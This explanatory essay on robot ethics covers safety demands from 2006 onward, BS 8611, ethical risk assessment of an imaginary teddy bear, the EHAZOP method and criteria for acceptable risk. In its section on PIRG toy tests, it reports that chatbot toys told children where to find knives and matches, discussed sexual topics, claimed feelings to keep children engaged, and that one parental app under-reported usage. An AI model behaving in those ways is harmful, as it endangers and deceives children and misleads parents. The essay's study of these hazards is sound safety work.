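# Risk and Security Measures for Robots and Intelligent Machines: What Robot Ethics Asks For

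## What robot ethics has asked for since 2004

Roboethics, or robot ethics, is the applied ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. There is no universally agreed definition of a robot, but *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines a robot as a powered mechanism that is programmable in two or more axes, moves within its environment and performs tasks with some autonomy. Autonomy here means only that the machine acts on its current state and sensor readings without a person stepping in. Delivery robots and robot vacuum cleaners fit this definition. A chatbot does not, because it has no body, and neither does a 3D printer, because it follows its instructions regardless of what is happening around it.

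Robot ethics covers care of the elderly, weapons, toys and jobs. From early on it has also covered practical worries: that a robot will hurt someone, that an outsider will take control of it, that nobody will be able to find out afterwards what happened or who was responsible, and that the robot will leak what its cameras and microphones record.

Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council, coined the name "roboethics" in 2002. It had its official launch at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, in Sanremo in early 2004, where philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists joined the robot builders (Veruggio and Operto, 2006, *Roboethics*). The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui described one group of builders who regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about near-term good and harm, or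 about long-term questions such as the gap between rich and poor countries.

The first systematic list of demands came two years later. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project that brought contributors together in Genoa in the spring of 2006. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) presents the results, which drew on more than 50 scientists and technologists. The contributors looked about ten years ahead. They set aside robot consciousness, robot rights and whether a machine could be a moral agent, and focused on the ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots, so the demands for safety are addressed to those people.

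### Five demands for commercial robots

Veruggio's contributors made five demands, each with a measure attached:

- Safety: operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly.
- Security: hardware and software keys should prevent inappropriate or illegal use.
- Traceability: a recorder like an aircraft's black box should register and document the robot's behaviour.
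- Identifiability: robots should have identification and serial numbers, as cars do.
- Privacy: encryption and passwords should protect the sensitive data that a robot needs for its work or acquires while doing it.

The list appears in the chapter on humanoids, robots with a human body plan, because the contributors thought that humanoids combine almost all the features of other robots and so raise nearly all the same problems. Its wording covers commercial robots in general. Veruggio asked only that standards committees set up working groups to "study the possibility" of international technical and legal rules. He also observed that robotics had not yet faced any dramatic ethical case, so the demands came before the evidence, in line with the precautionary principle, under which protective measures need not wait for full scientific proof of a threat.

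Safety and security are easy to confuse, and some languages have a single word for both. Safety means protecting people from harm caused by a machine's faults, limits or ordinary operation, while security means protecting the machine and its data from misuse by people or programs. If a robot mower runs over someone's foot because a sensor failed, that is a safety problem. A stranger taking control of the mower through its wireless link is a security problem, which becomes a safety problem once the stranger starts driving the mower.

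The safety demand looks the simplest of the five but is probably the hardest to meet. A switch that lowers a robot's autonomy is easy to build, but it is hard to know when to use it, because a person or some part of the machine has to detect that the robot can no longer be relied on to behave correctly. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two systems that a self-driving vehicle could use to work out its own position. The first is right 99% of the time and gives no warning when it is wrong. The second is right only 90% of the time but flags 99% of its failures. The vehicle would therefore drive on a wrong position without any alert 1% of the time with the first system and 0.1% of the time (10% × 1%) with the second. Undetected errors are what matter here, so the less accurate system is better, provided the vehicle can do something safe whenever a warning comes up, which would be nearly a tenth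 of the time. Araiza-Illan and colleagues remark that the first system is much more likely to be published in a leading research venue.

Traceability conflicts with privacy. A recorder detailed enough to explain an accident in someone's kitchen will also hold a lot of information about the kitchen and the people in it. Veruggio listed "Privacy vs. traceability of actions" among the open issues. Encryption helps only in part, because it limits who can read the data but not how much the robot collects.

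### Robots as products

The next influential restatement came from Britain, where two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science in September 2010. The group's five rules went online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) formally published them with only minor corrections. Winfield (2011), one of the drafters, called the wording a negotiated compromise and a first draft, which is a reason not to read it as closely as a statute.

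The drafters began from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that a robot must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself. Boden and colleagues reject these as a basis for real machines, partly because no robot can know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. Their more important objection is that Asimov addressed his laws to the robots, when a law has to bind the people who design and use them. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains part of the motive. The academics in the group agreed that the greatest moral danger lay in how eagerly people invest their own identity in machines. She argues that this confusion would let a company or a government set up a robot as the responsible party in its own place.

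The third rule proposed by Boden and colleagues states that robots are products and that designers should use processes which assure their safety and security. Societies already use standards, test methods and certification marks to make toys and household appliances safe to buy. Boden and colleagues want the same for robots before they reach the market, along with evidence that they are as secure as possible against hacking. The group also removed a phrase that would have allowed makers or owners to build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a taser against thieves. They think nobody should arm a robot to protect itself, because human safety always comes before the robot's.

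Most of the other demands of 2006 appear in the remaining rules. The second rule, on compliance with law, covers privacy. The drafters' example is a care robot that gathers information about a vulnerable person around the clock and sends it to a hospital. They considered this useful but wanted it weighed against the person's right to privacy and to refuse treatment, with a time limit on how long anyone keeps the data. The fifth rule covers identifiability, requiring that people can find out who is legally responsible for a robot. The drafters preferred the British system for cars, which have a registered keeper on a public body's files, to the one for dogs, whose owners don't have to register, because it would give an injured person somewhere to start. Under the fourth rule, which forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users, they wondered whether every robot should carry a visible bar code.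 None of the five rules requires the recorder demanded in 2006, so under the EPSRC scheme a victim could find out who was responsible for a robot but have no means of showing what it did.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raised a more basic objection. The word "product" suggests something ready to use out of the box, but some safety problems appear only once a robot has a place in a social setting such as a hospital, and they may be hard to predict. Boddington points out that what counts as safe depends on how one describes the robot's task. If a robot that brings medicines to a ward only has to move a trolley from one door to another, it is safe as long as it hits nobody. But if its task is to get medicines to patients, a late delivery can also harm someone, and a crash test won't reveal that risk. The objection seems right, but it shows only that robots need further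 checks after they are sold, not that the product rule is wrong.

### From principles to a request for law

The recorder appears again in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017 that asked the European Commission to propose a directive on robots and civil liability. The resolution itself had no legal force. It repeats all five of the 2006 demands, mostly in a stronger form.

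For identifiability, the Parliament wanted a Union-wide register for the categories of advanced robot that need one, perhaps under a new European agency. For traceability, it wanted advanced robots to have a black box with data on every transaction they carry out, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions", and it wanted anyone investigating an accident to have access to the source code. On security, it called for security by design, meaning protection built in from the start, and singled out machines inside the human body, where a hacker could endanger a life. On privacy, it went beyond encryption and called for data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more data than the task requires. On safety, it considered human control over intelligent machines essential at all times, and it wanted robots tested in real-life scenarios because laboratory tests do not reveal every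 risk.

An annex to the resolution contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees and two model "licences", one for designers and one for users. Under their licence, designers should build in obvious kill switches and make sure others can reconstruct the robot's decision-making steps. One line repeats the EPSRC product rule almost word for word, and the engineers' code likewise treats humans as the responsible agents.

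The resolution does not keep to this position throughout. Parliament stated that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage", but then asked the Commission to explore, for the long run, a legal status of electronic person for the most sophisticated robots, under which the robots would have to compensate for any damage they cause. This proposal is close to the outcome that worried Bryson.

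### Why guidance for AI software is not enough

A large literature on responsible artificial intelligence (AI) already existed when Araiza-Illan and colleagues met at the Dagstuhl informatics centre in Germany in September 2023. Their central claim is that responsible robotics is not a branch of responsible AI, because many robots contain no AI at all. For example, a robotic device that helps a disabled person eat may run on quite simple control software, but it still moves a utensil close to the person's face.

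They argue that a moving body poses risks that software alone does not. A robot applies force under program control and at scale. It can reach many people who never chose to deal with it. A pizza-delivery robot on a pavement, for example, will pass parents with pushchairs, children on their own and people who walk with difficulty. People also tend to attribute intentions to a thing that moves by itself towards a goal, and so misjudge what it will do next. Unlike a deleted app, a robot is still physically present in a corridor after someone switches it off.

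Robots also change privacy concerns. Guidance for AI mostly concerns data already collected, but a robot moves around a home with its cameras on, and its presence can feel like an intrusion even if it stores nothing. Araiza-Illan and colleagues cite a case in which a robot vacuum cleaner recorded a person using the bathroom and people at a robot company spread the footage on social media.

Physical force is a new risk only by comparison with software. Factory engineers have dealt with dangerous moving machines for generations, and the same authors insist that robot makers must keep to the safety standards of industrial automation. But those standards were usually written for known workplaces and trained staff, and a robot on a public pavement has neither. If its maker can change its behaviour overnight with a software update, the robot may also no longer behave as it did when it passed inspection.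 For this reason Araiza-Illan and colleagues spread accountability over five phases (design, preparation for deployment, updates, operation and maintenance) and want every change to hardware or software to be accountable.

They also recommend that an independent organisation verify a prototype before it is used in public spaces. Its inspectors would look at and listen to the machine, test it under normal and abnormal conditions, compare measurements with the specified limits, and review the circuit diagrams, software, documents and risk assessment. This programme is fairly concrete, but the list of what is still missing is long. It includes test beds for ethical harms and a system for reporting irresponsible incidents, both of which they expect in the medium term. The participants came mostly from rich Western countries, as they acknowledge, and did not cover the law.

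### Assessing the risk of a simple machine

All of these texts call for risk assessment, or for safety processes that depend on it, and the method is much older than robot ethics. Its three steps are identifying the hazards, judging the risks and reducing them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A short belt conveyor that carries parcels across a workshop is enough to show how the steps work.

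Before the first step, the assessor sets the machine's limits. The draft revision of ISO 12100, ISO's general machine-safety standard, lists limits of use, space and time: what the conveyor is for, how much room it and its users need, and how long it should last. The assessor then looks for hazards. The obvious one is the point where the belt runs onto the end roller, which can draw in fingers. A parcel can also fall on a foot, or the motor can start while somebody is cleaning the belt. The assessor also has to consider misuse, such as pulling out a jammed parcel while the belt is running. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, reproduced by Certifico, requires makers who sell in Europe to design protective measures that take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse and cover the machine's whole life, including dismantling and scrapping.

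The second step has two parts. The assessor first estimates each risk, considering factors such as how often hands come near the roller, how fast the belt moves, and whether the injury would be a bruise or a lost finger. The assessor then evaluates the risk by deciding whether it is low enough. There is no single prescribed technique for the estimate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery*, an Indian edition of the guidance that accompanies ISO 12100, describes various methods for each step.

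The third step is to reduce the risk in a set order. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must first eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk through design, then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally inform users of any risks that are still left. ISO (2010) likewise puts inherently safe design ahead of safeguarding. (ISO uses "three-step method" for this order of reduction, not for the whole process described here.) On the conveyor, the designer might first choose a roller that springs out of its mounting when something gets caught, then add a guard with a switch that stops the belt when anyone opens it. A warning label comes last because it works only if people read and obey it.

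All of these measures are safeguards, meaning anything in the design, protective devices or instructions that lowers a risk. The assessor repeats the assessment after each one, because safeguards introduce hazards of their own. If a guard makes clearing a jam slow, sooner or later someone will tape down its switch. The risk left at the end is called the residual risk, and it is hardly ever zero for a useful machine.

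Engineers also need to show that the safeguards work. Technical assurance means using tests, analysis and argument to justify confidence that a system has a stated property. For the conveyor, the property might be that the belt always stops before a hand can travel from the open guard to the roller. An engineer can time how long the belt takes to stop, open the guard a few thousand times, study what happens if the switch fails, and combine the results into an argument that a sceptical colleague could check.

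Even a good argument of this kind leaves open whether the engineer picked the right property. ISO 12100 does not cover risks to domestic animals, property or the environment, so an assessor can follow it perfectly and never consider whether a machine might hurt an animal. Veruggio's contributors counted danger to all living beings and to the environment as a safety problem, and British Standard BS 8611 adds ethical hazards such as deception. Someone has to decide which harms belong on the list before anyone can measure them. The evaluation in the second step is a decision too. Suppose the conveyor will crush one fingertip in fifty years of use, and a slower belt would prevent it. Measurement cannot settle whether to slow the belt, and the person who decides may well not be the one at risk of injury.

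The five demands of 2006 also mix technical questions with moral ones. An engineer can establish how hard an encryption scheme is to break, but deciding which data are "sensitive" takes a moral judgement. A hardware key will keep out anyone who lacks it, but someone must still decide which uses are "inappropriate". Even the demand that operators limit a robot's autonomy when its correct behaviour is not guaranteed depends on a view of what correct behaviour is and how strong a guarantee people are entitled to. Each step in making a robot safe and secure therefore requires asking which part an engineer can prove, which part calls for a moral judgement, and who should make that judgement.

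## Finding the ways a robot can harm people

An assessor can find most of a parcel conveyor's hazards by looking at it and working out where a finger could get caught. It is harder to see by inspection that a child might mistake a talking toy for a real friend, or that an old man might forget that the robot in his living room is watching his face. Risk assessment covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of, so robot makers also need a way to identify hazards like these.

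### A standard for ethical hazards

The best-known attempt to supply one is BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's (BSI) guide to the ethical design and application of robots. BSI published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), in April of that year and replaced it with a revised edition in March 2023. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call BS 8611 almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics.

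Its definitions follow those of machine safety. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The definition of harm is so broad that it covers even a toy making a child cry. The definition of risk differs slightly from the one used for machines, in which severity describes the harm rather than the exposure.

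The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of trust, loss of privacy, loss of employment and anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as if it were human). A table gives each hazard a risk, a mitigation, a comment and a way to check that the mitigation works. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, reproduces one row. The hazard is that a robot places inappropriate "trust" in a human, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. To mitigate this, the designer gives the robot a model of appropriate human control and makes sure it can reach a safe state whatever else it is doing. The mitigation is checked through software verification and expert guidance. An engineer can test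 whether the robot reaches the safe state, but deciding whose control is appropriate is a moral question, or sometimes a legal one.

Under the 2016 edition of the standard, designers should also assess perceived harm, because a robot that looks as if it might hit someone causes stress even if it never touches anyone. They should also consider which groups of humans or animals a new robot will affect.

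BS 8611 is guidance only. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, its foreword rules out any claim of compliance, so a toymaker cannot claim compliance on the box and an inspector cannot pass or fail a robot against the standard. BSI (2023) describes the new edition as guidance too, and lists updates to Table 1, Clause 5 (in the first edition, the ethical guidelines and measures) and Clause 7 (verification and validation), all meant to help users identify ethical risks better.

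### An imaginary teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle invented a robot to show what such an assessment looks like in practice. RoboTed is a teddy bear inspired by the one in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with its abilities reduced to roughly what engineers could build in 2020. It connects to the internet over WiFi, has cameras for eyes, and uses speech recognition and a chatbot that run on remote servers. It can shuffle and crawl. It learns its owner's face and name, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings songs, and acts as a child minder, letting parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere.

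The assessment lists 13 hazards, each with a level of high, medium or low. These four bear most directly on the toys that later reached the shops:

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
| Deception | The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep language that suggests feelings out of the chatbot |
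| Over-trust by parents | Parents come to rely on the child-minding function | High | Remove the function |
| Weak security | Hackers gain access to the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |

Addiction matters partly because it makes every malfunction worse. If face recognition fails one morning, an attached child finds that her bear no longer recognizes her. A bear that has to sleep limits playing time without a parent having to take it away. To avoid deception, the bear should never say that it likes the child or ask why she is sad. That might seem a big restriction for a companion toy, since a companion would say those things.

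The most drastic decision was to remove the child-minding function altogether, because Winfield and Winkle considered the risk of parents relying on it too much, and the consequences, too great. As with the conveyor, eliminating the hazard is the first choice. Removing the function also deals with another high-rated risk. The child might not know whether the bear is acting by itself or relaying her parents, so she might tell it a secret while they are listening, or tell it something she wants them to hear when they are not. That confusion can't arise if parents can't listen through the bear.

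Winfield and Winkle added several hazards that they did not find in BS 8611, including weak security and the lack of a data log for investigating accidents. They gave four hazards a high rating, including these two, and proposed a recorder to supply the missing log. They still call the standard's list an excellent starting point, which seems fair as long as nobody treats it as a complete checklist.

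### What happened when real toys went on sale

Within five years, toys similar to RoboTed were on the market. The American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund bought four of them, and Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One toy could not hold an internet connection, so the group could fully test only three: Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the xAI chatbot of the same name; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen. All three used large language models, programs that compose new replies from patterns learned in huge amounts of text. Earlier talking toys, such as Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015, could only choose from scripted lines.

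RoboTed's assessors had the right idea about addiction, but the toymakers did nearly the opposite of what the assessors recommended. Miko 3 rewarded each day of play with "gems" that a child could exchange for stickers. When a researcher told it that he wanted to play with his friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the makers of Miko 3 had intended the video to hold children back. Curio's Grok sometimes accepted a goodbye cheerfully and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. None of the toys had anything like a bedtime. Miko sold a subscription with daily time limits, but when the researchers set a 30-minute limit, the robot carried on because the limit applied only to a section of the phone app.

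The toys also used the kind of language that Winfield and Winkle had wanted to keep out. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if he went away, it replied that it "would feel very sad". Its maker's website described it as built to be a child's new best friend, and Kumma called itself the user's best AI friend in its default opening line.

None of the three toys was sold as a child minder in RoboTed's sense, although Miko's app could start a video call with the robot. Parents could still put too much trust in the toys' parental controls, as opposed to the robots themselves, and a careful parent who checks the app every week is more exposed to this risk than one who never looks. Miko's app showed parents 19 minutes of use for a week when the researchers had used Miko 3 for more than an hour. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring the child's experience, but the researchers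 found no information there about how a child had used the bear. Curio did better by providing full transcripts, which the researchers found reasonably accurate.

Kumma's setup required an unprotected wireless hotspot, and Windows warned that others might be able to see the data. Murray and colleagues report only that a stranger could in theory have connected, not that anyone did. Their privacy findings go further than RoboTed's privacy row, which concerned the theft of recordings. Much of the data left these toys because the makers had arranged it, and encrypting data in transit does not limit who receives it. Curio named four companies that may receive a child's personal information, while Miko's policy allowed sharing with unnamed partners and the storage of biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years.

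The RoboTed assessment has no row for the most alarming finding. Kumma told researchers where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. With a different language model selected, the bear explained step by step how to light a match. In conversations of up to an hour, it discussed sexually explicit topics and introduced new ones itself. Miko 3 and Grok were much more guarded, though Miko 3 still suggested where to find matches when the user's age was set to five. Winfield and Winkle gave their bear a chatbot and worried that it would sound too affectionate, but they did not list the risk that it would say something dangerous. In 2022, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues reprinted the same 13 rows in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, a follow-up with nine more co-authors.

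That is a serious omission, but an understandable one in 2020, when a designer might reasonably have pictured a chatbot that stuck to stories and songs. It also shows why a rating of high, medium or low is a poor guide to how complete an assessment is, because people can only rate the risks they have listed.

Researchers, not children, carried out the PIRG tests, and some questioned the toys persistently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way, and that the toys' answers varied between sessions. The tests therefore show that the hazards exist, but not how likely they are to harm anyone. For example, Miko 3 said it was sad, but without evidence that any child believed it, the tests cannot determine whether "medium" was the right level for deception.

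PIRG repeated the exercise in 2026 with seven toys. All seven gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, and two gave instructions for lighting a match, according to a PIRG associate in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. Two toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, produced sexually explicit answers. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Kumma had shown the same pattern a year before. In a new privacy problem, the Ropet Kamomo's camera took pictures unexpectedly even with its mode for minors switched on, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*.

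ConsumerAffairs reports better results for Kumma and Miko 3, which now lets parents turn off its chatbot. Outside pressure probably contributed. OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker after PIRG's first findings, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), and Amazon said in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that it had removed some products to review claims. By December 2026 consumer advocates were urging American states to ban the sale of AI toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). The two sets of toys were different, so the counts are weak evidence of whether the market as a whole got safer.

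In ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*, PIRG author R.J. Cross blames the toys' underlying chatbots, which she says were meant for adults. Such a toy is hard to assess because its most hazardous part comes from another company, and the toymaker may not know how that part will behave. Kumma's owners could choose between several language models through a website, so an assessment of the bear with one model might not hold with another.

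### Asking "what if" in a structured way

One response to a missing row is to stop relying on lists. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a technique safety engineers have long used to search for hazards systematically. In a chemical plant, a HAZOP team might take a single pipe and ask what would happen if there were more flow than intended, or less, or none. "More", "less" and "none" are guide words, meant to make people consider deviations they would not otherwise think of.

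EHAZOP (the E stands for "ethical") measures deviations against what the user expects, not against the design. A robot can work exactly as its engineers intended and still surprise the person who lives with it. There are seven guide words:

- More: a function or characteristic of the robot is greater than the user expects.
- Less: it is weaker or smaller than the user expects.
- Early: it occurs sooner than expected.
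- Late: it occurs later than expected.
- Opposite: it is the reverse of what the user expects.
- In addition: it comes along with something else that the user expected.
- Never: it does not happen, although the user expects it.

Participants apply these guide words to each of the robot's functions, alone or combined with its physical design, degree of autonomy or other requirements. Each combination becomes a question, such as "What if the robot did this earlier than the user expects?" or "What if it had less autonomy than the user thinks?" A facilitator keeps the discussion going, but participants may jump between guide words, and not every word will fit every function. Participants don't need technical vocabulary, so patients, relatives and members of the public can take part, as Menon and colleagues want.

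The method was tried on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research. One of Ari's assumed functions was to watch the user's actions and facial expressions for signs of loneliness and, if it detected any, suggest a video call to a family member.

The participants found seven hazards by applying the word "more" to this function. Four were fairly obvious. The user might regard any monitoring of the face as an invasion of privacy, or might forget that it is happening, so that their consent is no longer informed. The user might lose the ability or the initiative to arrange calls without help. Repeated offers might also break the user's concentration on a difficult task. The participants identified the other three only after a longer discussion. If Ari's interruptions feel like friendly concern, the user might come to prefer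 Ari to people who show less of it. A user whose expressions keep prompting offers of help might start to see their face as a problem, which the participants classed as dehumanisation. And if Ari misreads a contented user, that person might begin to doubt their feelings and conclude that they must be lonely. Menon and colleagues call this last hazard erosion of confidence and report that BS 8611 does not specifically identify it.

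Combining "more" with autonomy yielded the hazard of deception, because Ari might be learning when the user does and does not want to be monitored, without the user realising. "Opposite" yielded three further hazards. A robot that does the reverse of what people expect may lose their trust in all its functions. An invitation to socialise may clash with customs of seclusion at certain times of day or of life. The third, which Menon and colleagues call a lack of associative control, is another hazard they say is missing from BS 8611. Ari offers company only as a remedy for a bad state, which might gradually change what the user associates with company.

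How new these two hazards are depends on how finely one divides the known ones. The participants themselves noted that erosion of confidence happens because the user places inappropriate trust in Ari, and inappropriate trust was already a known hazard. But a designer who reads only "inappropriate trust" would probably think of someone relying on a robot to lift them, not of someone letting a robot tell them how they feel. Describing how the harm happens is more useful because it suggests a remedy. For instance, Ari could ask whether the user would like a call without suggesting that they look lonely.

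An EHAZOP workshop might also have revealed the hazard that RoboTed's assessors missed. Applying the word "more" to the function "answers the child's questions" could have led them to ask what happens if the bear tells a child more than her parents expect. But nobody ran that workshop, and the hazard is easier to see in hindsight.

The evidence for the method is thin. Menon and colleagues held one workshop, and its five participants also wrote the paper. They recorded 21 instances of hazards across two functions and Ari's physical design, but ran out of time to cover everything. The published results use only the guide words "more", "less" and "opposite". The function they left out was a reminder to take medication at a set time, for which "late" and "never" are the obvious words to try. The participants agreed that the process was useful and thought they would have been unlikely to find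 the subtler hazards without it, but no other group looked for hazards in the same robot without the guide words, so there is nothing to compare that judgement with.

The method does not seem to be settled either. Stories and Computing, the website of co-author Austen Rainer, lists ten guide words instead of seven, including "not enough", "too much" and "as well as". The site recommends EHAZOP only for robots that deal with the public, but adds that the method also works for AI with no body.

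### Whose judgement goes into the ratings

RoboTed's table lists hazards and assigns each one a risk level by judgement. Winfield and Winkle describe the levels as ratings of how likely the risk is to occur, and give no thresholds between them. A battery that catches fire and a child who believes that her bear loves her are both rated medium, although most parents would fix the battery first. The ratings also don't explain the decision to drop the child-minding function, which Winfield and Winkle justify by the severity of the consequences, a factor missing from the table.

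A clearer scale would help with batteries, whose failures engineers can count, but not much with over-trust. Winfield and Winkle say there are no agreed measures for over-trust or for the Uncanny Valley, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite lifelike. They add that cultural differences may make some people less vulnerable than others. Without a measure, two assessors who disagree about whether parents' over-trust is high or medium cannot settle the question by experiment.

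The follow-up by Winfield and colleagues shows how much an assessment's results depend on who carries it out. They applied the method to Purrble, a small plush toy already on sale that is designed to help children calm down. It has a fast, anxious heartbeat that slows when a child cuddles it. The mechanism is very simple. A counter goes up by one point when someone touches the toy's back and drops by 20 when someone turns it upside down. The assessors found no privacy or security hazards because Purrble has no network connection and stores no data. The makers of internet-connected bears could have avoided these hazards by leaving out both features.

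Most of Purrble's hazards were psychological and indirect. A child who depends on the toy may become more anxious when the batteries die, the opposite of its intended effect. Other children may see it as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. It might also upset family relationships, a risk the assessors gave all three ratings, low, medium and high, because it varied so much with the circumstances. Winfield and colleagues say such indirect hazards are hard to identify from BS 8611 alone, and they credit co-authors from fields such as psychology, ethics and social robotics with finding them.

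That is good evidence that a mixed group finds more, but this group's diversity was limited. Helena Webb, one of the co-authors, writes in Horizon's *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* that the participants were researchers interested in smart toys and responsible robotics, some of whom worked on Purrble itself. People who have worked on a toy know things outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to think well of it. Ari's assessors likewise discussed other cultures' customs without including people who practise them.

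Both groups of researchers accept this criticism. Winfield and Winkle call ethical risk assessment subjective and say that design teams cannot rely on their own judgement. They want teams to involve potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, to have psychologists or social scientists ask the right questions and interpret the answers, and to repeat the assessment throughout the product's life. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that using themselves as participants may have introduced biases. They propose a larger study with a diverse group of stakeholders, all the guide words and another robot, Kaspar. They also propose comparing their method with others, including the one used for RoboTed.

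The reply is stronger on finding hazards than on rating them. A parent in the room might well have asked what else the bear would talk about, and a second assessment after a change of chatbot would have given the team another chance to ask. But asking ten diverse users how likely over-trust is does not measure that likelihood if they disagree. They may have good reasons to disagree, since the same robot can be harmless to one user and harmful to another. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 had already warned that validating a robot's ethics could produce different outcomes with different users. A team can report the range of opinions, but somebody still has to choose the level that goes into the table.

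Repeated assessment also costs money, and BS 8611 does not require anyone to spend it. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a company that adopted every mitigation could still make an adequate return. They are not too troubled that some toys might become unsellable, and mention My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that Germany banned for privacy reasons. They also see considerable value in a quality mark for responsibly designed robot toys, which parents could look for on the box.

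## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A design team could agree on how likely and how severe each harm is and still not know whether to put the robot on sale. Whether it is acceptable to impose a risk on people also depends on whether they consented, what they get in return and what the alternatives were. Hardly anyone would judge a one-in-a-million chance of a broken hip the same way for a stuntman as for a patient in a hospital corridor.

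In a 2006 passage on neuro-robotics, Veruggio's contributors asked under what conditions deployment is acceptable, when it becomes acceptable to deploy more, and how to weigh the risks against the possible benefits. They left these questions open. Regulators, standards writers and philosophers offer at least six criteria for answering them, and the criteria are easiest to compare on a single case.

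### An invented hospital

In this invented example, hospital porters push trolleys of linen, meals and medicines. The trolleys injure 4 people per million trips, all of them porters. The hospital is thinking of buying delivery robots that would injure 2 people per million trips, all of them patients.

| Injuries per million trips | Porters | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porters' trolleys | 4 | 0 | 4 |
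| Delivery robots | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Total injuries halve, but the patients' risk rises from zero, so a salesman would emphasize the drop in total injuries and a patients' lawyer would emphasize the new risk to patients.

We can turn these rates into risks for individual people by assuming that the hospital makes 500,000 trips a year, employs 100 porters and treats 50,000 patients. The trolleys then injure two porters a year, so each porter has a 1 in 50 chance of injury. The robots would injure one patient a year, an average risk of 1 in 50,000 per patient. We also assume that the porters keep their jobs, since redundancies would be a separate harm.

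### Adding up the harm

The simplest criterion is expected harm. For everything that could go wrong, multiply the probability by the severity, then add up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

The hospital should buy the robots if this sum, set against the benefits, comes out better than the alternatives. There is a humane argument for this way of thinking, which people often find cold. If the hospital keeps its trolleys, one more person gets hurt every year than with the robots, and that person matters no less for being a porter. Someone who knew she would be one of the 50,100 people in the building, but not whether she would be a porter or a patient, would also want the robots, because they halve her chance of injury.

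Adding up harms requires putting them all on one scale, and a count of injuries leaves out severity. If porters mostly bruise their ankles and patients mostly break their hips, halving the number of injuries could easily increase the total harm. With these rates, the robots do more harm than the trolleys once the average patient's injury is more than twice as bad as the average porter's. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes attempts to measure all health effects in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are) or all harms in money. It also reports critics' objection that such scales depend on controversial value assumptions.

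Even a perfect measurement of costs and benefits would not account for who gets hurt. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, objects that balancing costs and benefits tends to ignore other ethical considerations and sets no upper limit on the risk that any one person may have to bear. A large enough benefit to everyone else would therefore justify almost any risk to that person.

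Defenders of the sum can answer by building fairness into it. Prioritarianism, for example, gives extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off. In *Toward a Responsibility‑Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (KTH, 2018), Per Wikman-Svahn and Lars Lindblom defend a version that also takes account of people's responsibility for their own situation, and argue that it can accommodate many of the plausible ethical requirements on how a society manages risk. This seems an improvement, but choosing the weights is now a moral judgement, and accident records can't supply them. If the two kinds of injury are equally severe, the hospital should buy the robots when a patient's injury counts 1.9 times as much as a porter's and refuse them when it counts 2.1 times as much.

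### No riskier than a person

A second approach compares the robot's risk with a human's instead of pricing injuries. Stahl reports in *Pflegeroboter*, a 2018 German book on care robots, that the 2016 edition of BS 8611 suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a robot should not pose a higher risk than a human performing the same operation.

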